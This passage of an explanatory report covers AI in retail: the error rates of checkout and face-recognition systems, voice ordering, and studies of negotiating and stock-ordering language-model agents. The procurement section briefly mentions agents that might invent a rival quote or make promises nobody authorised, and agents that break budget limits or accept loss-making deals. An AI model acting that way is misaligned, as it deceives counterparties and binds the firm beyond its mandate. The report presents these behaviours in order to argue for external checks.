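Only 90 of the 288 alerts, or 31 per cent, are correct. Fully scanned baskets outnumber baskets with an unscanned item by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are real cases. A supplier could truthfully call this detector 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 baskets correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate.

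If b is the share of baskets with an unscanned item, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other baskets that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

In a shop where one basket in 1,000 has an unscanned item, about 4 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. For nine in ten alerts to be correct in the original shop, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 fully scanned baskets, a twentieth of its actual rate.

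An unscanned item isn't necessarily a theft either. If 80 of the 100 shoppers had made a mistake, and the detector caught mistakes and thefts equally well, only 18 of the 288 alerts, or one in 16, would involve a thief.

The harm from a false alert depends on how the shop responds. If the till displays a message asking the shopper to check that the last item scanned, an honest person loses perhaps 15 seconds, so the 198 false alerts take up about 50 minutes of shoppers' time in total. If a guard confronts everyone the system flags, the false alerts lead to 198 public accusations, and the guard also accuses 72 people who merely forgot to scan something.

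A prompt probably recovers most of the goods too, since forgetful shoppers will scan the item and some thieves will do the same once they know the camera recorded them. In 2025 Tesco introduced, in some UK shops, a prompt that replays a short video of the item on the screen, so the shopper can see what the alert is about without an employee having to explain it. The main risk is that people learn to dismiss a prompt that is wrong two times out of three, so the shop should still try to reduce false alerts. An employee can help anyone who repeatedly dismisses the prompt, starting by offering to rescan the item.

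### Face recognition against a watchlist

Face recognition starts with a list of people whom a shop wants to keep out. Staff upload a photograph, and software converts the face into a set of numbers known as a template. A camera near the entrance captures every visitor's face, and the software makes a template of that too. If the visitor's template is similar enough to one on the list, staff receive an alert. Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* describes a system that the grocery company Foodstuffs South Island tested in Christchurch, New Zealand. Its alerts contain the person's name, the camera image, the time and place, and a risk category. Within seconds, the software deletes the faces of people who don't match.

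A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because the software compares each visitor with everyone on it. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a shop with 5,000 visitors a day and 1,000 people on its list will average five false alerts a day. With 10,000 people on the list, it will average 50. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false alerts, but the software then misses more of the people the shop is looking for.

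In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to protect customers from false facial-recognition matches in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. According to the complaint, Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" in its watchlist and collected tens of thousands of images, including blurry phone photographs. It did not test the system's accuracy before using it. One supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification.

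The system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single photograph led to more than 900 alerts from over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle, according to the FTC's guidance on the case. A photograph uploaded in the Bronx led to more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99 per cent of them from around Los Angeles. A simple rule suspending any entry that matched people in distant cities on the same day could have caught both faults.

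Most entries included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Employees followed and searched customers and accused some in front of their families. CBS News reported that one employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distraught that her mother missed work. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian communities.

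Rite Aid disputed the allegations, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, but it settled the case, so no court ruled on them. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them.

Foodstuffs North Island designed its trial more carefully, with advice from New Zealand's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. From 8 February to 7 September 2024, it used face recognition in 25 supermarkets to look for people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, particularly violent offenders. According to the Office, shops did not share watchlists, staff could not add anyone under 18, and two trained employees had to verify each alert. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from 90 to 92.5 per cent similarity.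 It did so after false matches had harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025).

The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits and repeated scans of one person, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches. They did not confirm the other 534, or 31 per cent, which is why a person needs to check each alert before anyone acts on it.

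Staff still approached nine people they had misidentified, and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). That is one error per 25 million face scans, or one per 194 alerts. But most people whose faces the cameras scanned were never at risk of a confrontation. In *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*, Consumer NZ argues for counting only the people staff approached, which it estimates at about 875. On that basis, staff got the wrong person about once in every 97 approaches.

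The true number may be higher because the records were incomplete. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen counts 117 potential failures of the verification process in the inquiry's report. Of these, 104 are cases with unclear or missing notes, so 117 is better read as an upper limit on the number of misidentified shoppers. Because of these gaps, Foodstuffs can't be sure how many innocent people its staff approached.

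Two checks also give less protection if both people look at the same poor image. In 2024 staff wrongly removed Te Ani Solomon from a supermarket in Rotorua after the software matched her with an offender. Karaitiana Taiuru, an adviser on Māori digital matters, says in Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings' facial recognition rollout* (2026) that people in Australia then checked her photograph and also misidentified her. The Privacy Commissioner could not be fully confident that the software was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, because its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population.

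An evaluator of the trial found a 16 per cent reduction in harm and estimated that the system had prevented more than 100 serious incidents, including assaults, according to Supermarket News' *Foodstuffs FR Trial Meets Privacy Standards*. Foodstuffs paid for the evaluation. Sagen points out that shops without the system stopped reporting regularly, so the study came to rely on changes over time instead of a full comparison between shops. Violence might have fallen for other reasons, which makes the 16 per cent figure uncertain. The Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with privacy law because of its safeguards. By early 2026 Foodstuffs' two companies were using face recognition permanently in 28 supermarkets, according to Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*.

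The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's uses Facewatch's facial recognition system to look for shoplifters and people who abuse staff. It had the system in 55 shops by July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas (Retail Gazette, *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting*, 2026). Facewatch claims 99.98 per cent accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that this figure covers the software and a human check, but not what shop staff do after they receive an alert.

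In August 2026 two managers at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, London, ordered Matt Arnold to leave while he was buying drinks for a comedy night. Sainsbury's and Facewatch say that the facial recognition software had correctly identified someone else and that staff confronted the wrong man. They gave the same explanation when staff removed Warren Rajah from another London branch in January. Neither case would count against the 99.98 per cent accuracy figure. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*, alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, by which time the person who triggered one may have left.

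A correct facial recognition match can also lead to a false accusation if the watchlist entry is wrong. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long that he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had paid for a single packet of cat treats, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). Better matching software would not have prevented this accusation, so a second employee should watch the footage of an alleged offence before anyone is added to a list.

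Sainsbury's says theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46 per cent where it uses the cameras. That would be a large benefit for its staff, but the figure comes from the company's own records. Police-recorded shoplifting in England and Wales also fell by 4 per cent in the year to March 2026, and some offenders may have gone to other shops. Comparing these branches with similar ones that don't have the system would give a better estimate of its effect.

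### Voice ordering

At a drive-through, a microphone records the customer, and software turns the speech into text. A language model matches the text to items, sizes and extras on the menu. The system reads the order back or displays it, then sends it to the till and the kitchen. Engine noise, an unfamiliar accent or a passenger who changes their mind can lead to a wrong order.

In 2023, the US fast-food chain Taco Bell began introducing AI voice ordering, which reached more than 500 restaurants. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that in one widely shared video, a customer crashed the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water. In another, a customer who had just ordered a large Mountain Dew was asked what they wanted to drink. Dane Mathews, the company's chief digital and technology officer, acknowledged mixed results.

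Taco Bell now advises its restaurants to monitor the AI drive-thru system closely and use human staff alongside it at busy times, according to Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025). This is sensible because one confused order delays every car behind it. But it reduces the savings, since a restaurant needs the most help when it is busy.

An external limit on quantities could have prevented the water order. Better speech recognition would not have, because the software had apparently recognized the number correctly. If the till blocked orders for more than 20 of any item until an employee approved them, a prank would take up a few seconds of the restaurant's time, and a real order for a school trip could still go through.

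### What to check before accepting a system

A buyer should ask for error rates for different groups of customers as well as the overall average. Suppose parents with small children make up a tenth of shoppers, and a camera wrongly flags 11 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of everyone else. The average is 2 per cent, far below the rate for parents. For face recognition, the groups should include skin tone, sex and age.

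The shop can recruit volunteers from each group to fill typical baskets and deliberately leave an item unscanned in some of them. By the 3/p rule, the shop needs about 300 fully scanned baskets per group with no false alerts to show that the false-alert rate is below 1 per cent. The baskets should include awkward products such as loose fruit, multipacks and goods with reduced-price stickers. Staff should also check a random sample of baskets that the system didn't flag, to find out what it misses. If the results are good enough, the shop can introduce the system in stages, as with a warehouse robot.

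Customers need a receipt they can dispute. It should arrive while they still remember what they took, and list each item at the price displayed when they took it, even if an AI agent sets the prices. A button beside each item should lead to a refund or to a person who can review the recording. The number of disputes will understate the number of errors, since few people will complain about an extra 80p. Comparing receipts with test shoppers' written lists of what they took can give a better estimate.

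People accused through face recognition need a way to challenge the accusation that doesn't put all the work on them. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to show that he was not on its list. The shop that made the mistake should handle the complaint itself and suspend any disputed entry while it investigates. Bunnings, a hardware chain that has introduced face recognition at two shops in New Zealand, says it has processes for misidentified customers, including one that follows Māori custom.

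Staff must be free to overrule the system. Any employee should be able to cancel an alert without asking a manager. Before anyone approaches a customer, two people should compare the customer in person with both photographs. Alerts should expire after a few minutes or when the person leaves. The shop should record how often each branch cancels alerts, because staff who never cancel any are probably not checking them, but it shouldn't penalise employees for cancelling.

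The tills have to keep working when the network or the model fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including supermarket tills in Australia. A till should store the current prices locally, record sales while offline and upload them later. Each sale needs a unique number so that a repeated upload doesn't charge the customer twice. Card payments are harder because an offline till can't confirm that the customer has enough money, so the shop has to set a spending limit for offline card payments and keep enough change to accept cash.

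The buyer should test this before opening day:

- Disconnect the network during a simulated busy hour, then reconnect it and compare every sale with the bank's records.
- Switch off the camera model and confirm that customers can still scan and pay.
- In a shop that bills automatically, cut the power to the sensors while people are inside, and confirm that the exits open and that staff can charge for the goods by hand.

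## Letting agents negotiate and buy

A shop can usually refund a checkout error the same day. But an AI agent that buys stock or equipment may commit the firm to a contract lasting months, and the supplier has no duty to be lenient about a mistake.

### From mandate to payment

A firm gives its procurement agent a mandate that sets out what to buy, which suppliers to approach and what terms the agent may accept. The agent messages a supplier, and the two exchange offers. An offer usually combines a few figures, such as quantity, price and payment date, with some free text. When one side accepts, the agent records the contract, and the firm's payment system later pays the invoice.

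The mandate also has to specify which trade-offs the agent may make. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* gives the example of a buyer who will pay sooner in return for a discount. It notes that the largest 20 per cent of a company's suppliers typically account for 80 per cent of its spending, and that buyers normally negotiate only with those. A chatbot can negotiate with 2,000 of the others at the same time, so a badly written mandate could produce up to 2,000 bad contracts.

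Acceptance is the step to check most carefully. A poor offer costs nothing while the two sides are still negotiating, but once the agent accepts, the supplier may start making the goods. A careful firm will assume that acceptance is legally binding, even if this is uncertain, and run its checks before the agent sends it.

### Walmart and Pactum

Walmart uses negotiation software from Pactum to bargain with its suppliers' human representatives. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) described Walmart as using it at scale for payment terms and discounts. Its use seems to have widened. In 2023, the chatbot handled smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart uses itself, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart also lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently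 purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, by contrast, a person approves the final agreement.

Outsiders have confirmed that the system exists and roughly what it does, but the figures for its benefits come from Walmart or Pactum. In the first pilot, Walmart reached agreement with 64 per cent of participating suppliers, against a goal of 20 per cent, and saved 1.5 per cent, according to the trade association ASCM. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* cites a later company release that put these figures at 68 per cent and 3 per cent. Pactum's chief executive told Fortune (2021) that Walmart gained between 2.8 and 6.8 per cent per deal. An MIT Sloan Management Review article by two academics, Mary Lacity and Remko van Hoek, gives average savings of 7 to 10 per cent, but they relied on what companies told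 them, and van Hoek had previously written about the programme with a Walmart executive.

These savings may cover different goods and years, and it is unclear what Walmart would have paid without the chatbot. If the 3 per cent applies only to the 68 per cent of suppliers that agreed to a deal, the saving across all the suppliers approached is about 2 per cent.

Favourable survey results need the same care. According to the company release, 83 per cent of suppliers found the chatbot easy to use. In the academics' account, 67 per cent found it easy to use and 83 per cent liked being able to make a counteroffer. The figures may come from different surveys, but a buyer should ask to see the questions. A Thunderbird School of Global Management teaching case on the Walmart and Maersk pilots also records difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

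Walmart's results are weak evidence of how a language model would perform if it could write its own offers. Lacity and van Hoek describe the chatbots they studied as deterministic, meaning that the software chose among alternatives buyers had approved in advance.

### A negotiation with a known best result

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba this freedom in 9,840 negotiations. One agent sells a product that costs $30 to make, and the other buys it to resell at $60. They bargain over a quantity and a single total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

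The expected profits are

buyer's profit = $60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − $30 × quantity.

Suppose a buyer with low demand orders 40 units. Because demand varies and the buyer can't sell more units than it has, it should expect to sell about 36, for about $2,160. The goods cost $1,200 to make, which leaves a surplus of about $960. The two sides would split this evenly if the buyer paid $1,680. Paying $2,300 might look profitable to an agent that assumes all 40 units will sell for $2,400, but the buyer should expect to lose about $140.

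The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own, given what it can infer from the other's offers. If the buyer makes the first offer, the quantity in the offer reveals the buyer's demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. Negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average.

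The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them and captured 95.4 per cent of the available surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average.

| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Surplus captured | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
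| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | None |

The stronger models took longer because they made and rejected more offers before settling. To penalise delay, the game multiplies each side's profit by a discount factor after every round. With a factor of 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round counts for 81 per cent of its value. After discounting, the agents kept 66.2 per cent of the surplus, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. But a round between two agents takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test. Extra rounds would cost a firm much more if a person had to review each offer.

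The loss-making deals are more worrying, because every agent had instructions to reject them. Nearly all came from two older models that do not reason step by step before they answer. GPT-4o-mini made a loss-making deal 36.2 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20 per cent. The third model in the weakest tier, which does reason, made one 2.9 per cent of the time. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Sellers made fewer mistakes, probably because they only had to multiply the quantity by $30.

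In an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models, all now old, bargained over cars, electronics and property. As buyers, they broke a simpler limit by exceeding their budgets, at rates from 0.36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini had the worst record in the newer study at avoiding a loss, even though it was the best of these nine at keeping to a budget. Working out an expected profit takes more steps than comparing a price with a budget. A supplier's evidence that its agent respects budgets therefore does little to show that the agent can recognise a bad contract.

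Liang and Xu conclude that instructions alone are enough to prevent loss-making deals with the stronger models, but that conclusion is too strong for a firm that makes thousands of purchases. The strongest tier made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations, but by the 3/p rule the true rate could still be as high as about one in 240. When the strongest models from different providers bargained with each other, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side. An automatic profit check is cheap enough to use with any model.

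### Providers and patience

When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 40 per cent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. A high share for the buyer could mean either that the model buys well or that it sells badly. Liang and Xu separated these explanations by pairing the three providers' strongest models with one another.

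| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max was a reasonable buyer but a poor seller. Gemini-3-Pro opened with demands for 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus, whereas Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to respond with a price that covered its costs plus a margin. These patterns persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language does not explain them.

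Patience had a larger effect. The prompts told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting (its discount factor), and the side that would lose less usually got more. Buyers took 70.9 per cent of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller and 40.2 per cent when they were much less patient. The equilibrium shares would be about 91 and 13 per cent, so the agents split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. The experiment's main factors together explain only about 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for 90 per cent of that explained part, so individual deals remain hard to predict.

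A firm can prompt its agent with a discount factor (a measure of patience) that differs from the firm's real one. With a real factor of 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers when the prompt stated it truthfully. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient than the firm really was, even though patience is normally an advantage in bargaining. These gains may be overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. Also, a real supplier would not know the number in the agent's prompt. A firm should try different settings on its own cases and then confirm the best one on new cases.

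The game is also much simpler than procurement. It has one product and one supplier, so a buyer can't threaten to go elsewhere. Both sides know the production cost and the retail price, and nobody delivers late or sends faulty goods. Liang and Xu left out approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off so that they could measure the models themselves. The 19.2 per cent figure therefore describes weak models without safeguards, and a firm with a working profit check should sign far fewer such contracts. The general patterns are more likely to last than the exact rates, which will change as providers update their models.

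### When a weaker agent goes unnoticed

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who each had a budget of $100. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded with one another without consulting anyone. The company ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods according to only one of them, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

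Everyone in the real market had a Claude Opus 4.5 agent. In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

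People did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed markets, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The sample is too small to rule out that some people noticed. But a firm would probably find the difference harder to notice than they did, because they saw the results of all four markets side by side and a firm normally sees only the deal its agent made.

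Anthropic's result suggests that a more capable model gets its user a better deal. Liang and Xu found the same when both agents came from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 took 52.3 per cent of the surplus when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini took only 35.2 per cent when it bought from GPT-5.2. When the agents came from different providers, however, Qwen3-Max sold badly even though it is its provider's strongest model. Liang and Xu say that a provider's bargaining style can outweigh capability. Their evidence is limited, since they never paired one provider's strong model with another's weak one, but it does show that equally prominent models can perform very differently in the same role. A firm that upgrades within one provider's range can reasonably expect better terms, but one choosing between providers should test each model in the role it will have.

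Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Anthropic's market. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on patience, because a discount factor, unlike an aggressive tone, changes how much each side loses by waiting.

### One purchase through five limits

Suppose a chain of shops wants fan heaters that it can sell for $30 each. It forecasts demand of about 400, which means that it should expect to sell about 360 if it orders 400. The agent finds a supplier at $20 each. The order costs $8,000 and should bring in $10,800. Ordinary software outside the model applies five external limits before the agent can accept or pay:

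- The price must not exceed $24 per heater.
- Expected sales revenue must exceed the total payment.
- The supplier must be on an approved list, which also holds its bank details.
- The payment must match a signed authority that names the supplier's account, the exact amount and an expiry date.
- A manager must approve any order above $15,000.

The signed authority is a short digital document containing the payment details. Once a contract has passed the other checks, the firm's finance system creates the document and signs it with a secret key that the agent can't access. If anyone changes the amount or the account, the signature no longer matches and the payment system rejects the payment. Each authority works only once, which prevents duplicate payments.

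Walmart has announced simpler payment controls for shoppers who use AI agents. Customers can set a spending limit or require approval for every purchase, and can withdraw an agent's access at any time, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. The agent never gets the card details. Customers can still return goods if the agent makes a mistake, according to Exame's *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (2026). A firm that buys from a supplier may not have that right, so checks before acceptance matter more.

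The table shows what the five limits would do with seven mistakes in the heater order.

| Mistake | Order | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to a stubborn supplier | 400 at $25 | Price ceiling |
| It accepts a volume discount on too many heaters | 700 at $18 | Profit check |
| It accepts a bargain from an unknown seller | 400 at $15 | Approved suppliers |
| It believes a forged email with new bank details | 400 at $20, paid to a thief | Signed payment authority |
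| It relies on a forecast with an extra zero | 4,000 at $18 | Human approval |
| It accepts the first offer below the ceiling | 400 at $23 | Nothing |
| It buys heaters that the chain already has | 400 at $20 | Nothing |

The 700 heaters would cost $12,600, but the chain can expect to sell only about 400 of them, for $12,000. The price per heater is good and the total is too small to need a manager's approval, so only the profit check catches the loss. The profit check fails when the forecast is wrong, because it uses the same forecast as the agent. A manager who knows that the chain usually sells 400 heaters should question an order for 4,000, unless they approve orders out of habit.

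Checks can also give the wrong result when a contract misstates the total. Liang and Xu found four deals in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price of one unit as the total payment. If the heater contract gave the total as $20, the profit check would calculate an enormous profit. The software should therefore calculate the total from the quantity and unit price, and reject any contract that states a different total.

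An agent can also get excellent terms on something the buyer doesn't need. One of Anthropic's employees ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. For the heaters, a sixth check against the stock record would catch this error if the record is accurate. The accuracy of stock records is also the main difficulty for agents that order stock routinely.

An agent that negotiates in free text can make commitments that none of the five limits detect. It might promise to buy again next year, or invent a rival quote to get a discount. In Anthropic's market, one agent told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. The simplest remedy is to let the agent send only numbers and standard clauses. When Liang and Xu did roughly this, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent and the share of surplus captured fell from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent. Many firms would accept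 these reductions to avoid unauthorised promises.

The order at $23 is the hardest mistake to catch, because every figure in it is acceptable. The chain still expects a profit of $1,600, but it has paid $1,200 more than it needed to. Two hundred such orders a year would waste $240,000 without triggering an alarm. Lowering the ceiling to $21 would stop this order but also block every purchase if the market price rose to $22.

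A generous budget may even cause the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and that some revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price. The firm can give the agent a target price, such as $20, and keep the $24 ceiling in the outside software, so the agent can't reveal the ceiling.

The firm can test whether its agent negotiates well by sending a random share of similar purchases to human buyers and comparing the prices. If prices for comparable goods typically vary by about 10 per cent around their average, the firm would need about 175 purchases by each method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3 per cent difference. A large retailer could make that many in weeks, but a small shop might never make enough similar purchases and would do better to get a second quote before each large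 order.

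## Letting agents order stock

An order for more stock is usually smaller than a contract with a new supplier, but a shop places one every few days, and each order affects how much the shop needs to order next time. These orders also affect other firms, because suppliers use them to decide how much to buy or make.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise that began at MIT in the 1960s according to *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), demonstrates the problem. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three order beer from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to one another, and shipments take about two weeks. The team tries to keep the total cost of unsold stock and late deliveries low.

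Suppose customers have bought 100 cases a week for months, and each firm aims to have three weeks' worth of orders in stock or on the way. One week, customers buy 105. The retailer expects this to continue, so its target rises from 300 cases to 315. It orders 105 cases to replace what it sold and 15 more to reach the new target. The wholesaler's incoming orders have risen from 100 to 120, so it raises its target by 60 and orders 180. The table continues the example, assuming for simplicity that orders reach the next firm immediately.

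| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 120 | 105 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 420 | 0 |
| Factory brews | 100 | 1,380 | 0 |

Each firm's increase is four times its customer's, so five extra cases in the shop become 1,280 at the factory. A week later the retailer's order falls back to 105, the firms above it have too much stock, and the factory stops brewing. This is the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up the supply chain. Firms can cause it just by treating each order as a reliable sign of future demand, even if none of them panics or miscalculates.

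More cautious forecasts would make the swings much smaller. If each firm moved its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest order, the factory would brew about 14 extra cases in the first week. But human players often make the swings worse by forgetting the beer they have already ordered. A wholesaler that is 20 cases short may order 20 more every week until the first delivery arrives, and end up with 60.

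### AI agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with language models. Every week, each agent received its firm's stock level, unfilled orders and latest incoming order, and chose how much to order. A case in stock cost 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer cost 1.00. The researchers compared the results with 12 games played in teams by more than 100 students at Georgia Tech.

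The best configuration averaged a cost of 652 over 20 weeks, about 80 per cent below the student average of 3,207. It combined a small Qwen model from Alibaba with a spending cap and current data on customer demand. The paper's text identifies the model as Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results list an older one, Qwen2.5 3B. Without a spending cap or current demand data, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students', while the older GPT-4o mini's were more than twice as high as the students'.

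A few bad games account for much of the students' high average. Student teams' costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, even after the researchers excluded one game that cost 208,920. The median team spent 1,735. The best agent configuration cost 62 per cent less than that, and the best student team came close to matching it. The agents' advantage over a typical team is large, but a firm that replaces competent planners with agents shouldn't expect to save 80 per cent.

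### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the customer demand and the instructions the same. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average cost.

| Model, without extra help | Average cost | Worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
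| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, although the task was the same each time. A firm that tested it once might get an excellent result, then a terrible one the next time. Thirty runs are too few to show how bad the worst run in a hundred would be.

Costs also varied among the student teams, from 1,582.5 to 14,755 in their 25-week games, again with one extreme game excluded. But that variation was between different teams, whereas the variation in each row of the table comes from one model in one situation. A manager can allow for a planner known to over-order more easily than for an agent that over-orders in some runs and not in others.

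Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip compares orders for the same week across identical games. For a given week, the measure is

variance of this firm's orders across runs ÷ variance of its customer's orders across runs.

A ratio above 1 means that the differences grow as they move up the chain. For example, if the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of three runs, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12, the wholesaler's orders are four times as spread out and the ratio is 16. Differences can also grow over time within one firm, because an unusually large order in week 3 changes the amount of stock in week 6.

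With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely, especially in later weeks. The researchers then fixed customer demand at four cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, with greater variation further up the chain, so changes in demand could not have caused it.

A simplified mathematical model explains why. Suppose that each firm's target stock includes a random error with variance σ². The variance of the orders from the kth firm in the chain is then at least

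2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

Here θ is the number of weeks of orders in the target, and λ is how far the forecast moves towards the latest order. For the cautious firms described earlier, θ is 3 and λ is 0.1, which makes Γ about 1.7. If the errors in the targets have a standard deviation of 5 cases, the retailer's orders will have a standard deviation of about 7 cases and the factory's at least 23. Cautious forecasts keep the response to customers small, but each agent still adds its own errors to those it receives. The model is only a guide because it allows negative orders and assumes fixed delivery times.

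### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for an inconsistent language model is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order. Costly extremes remained, and orders still varied substantially between runs. Using the middle answer instead of the most frequent one gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the models have no stable method for ordering stock. If most of the answers overreact to a shortage or ignore beer already on its way, the order chosen by vote will have the same mistake. This explains why voting doesn't fix bad decisions, but it doesn't fully explain why runs differ, because a mistake shared by every answer would produce the same bad order each time.

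Close votes could account for the rest. Suppose the model has a 52 per cent chance of answering "20 cases" and a 48 per cent chance of answering "30". A vote of 100 answers will choose 30 about a third of the time. Two games that start out identical can then diverge in an early week, and the delays and the other firms' reactions enlarge the difference. Voting would have to remove nearly all the disagreement at every firm to prevent this.

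### Spending caps, shared data and training

A cap on total spending cut average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. The cap limits how much an agent can buy when it overreacts, but doesn't improve its forecasts. For Qwen-3 4B, the saving was only 3 per cent in the main comparison but 22 per cent in the 25-week game, perhaps because large mistakes had more time to build up.

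Long and colleagues set the cap at twice the total customer demand, which they knew because they had designed the game. A real firm would have to rely on a forecast, and if demand tripled, a cap based on that forecast would leave shelves empty. A cap on total spending also allows one huge order early on, which a limit on each order would prevent. In the worked example, a limit of 150 cases would have kept the factory to 150 in the first week instead of 1,380. Someone would need the authority to raise the limit quickly before a heatwave or a promotion.

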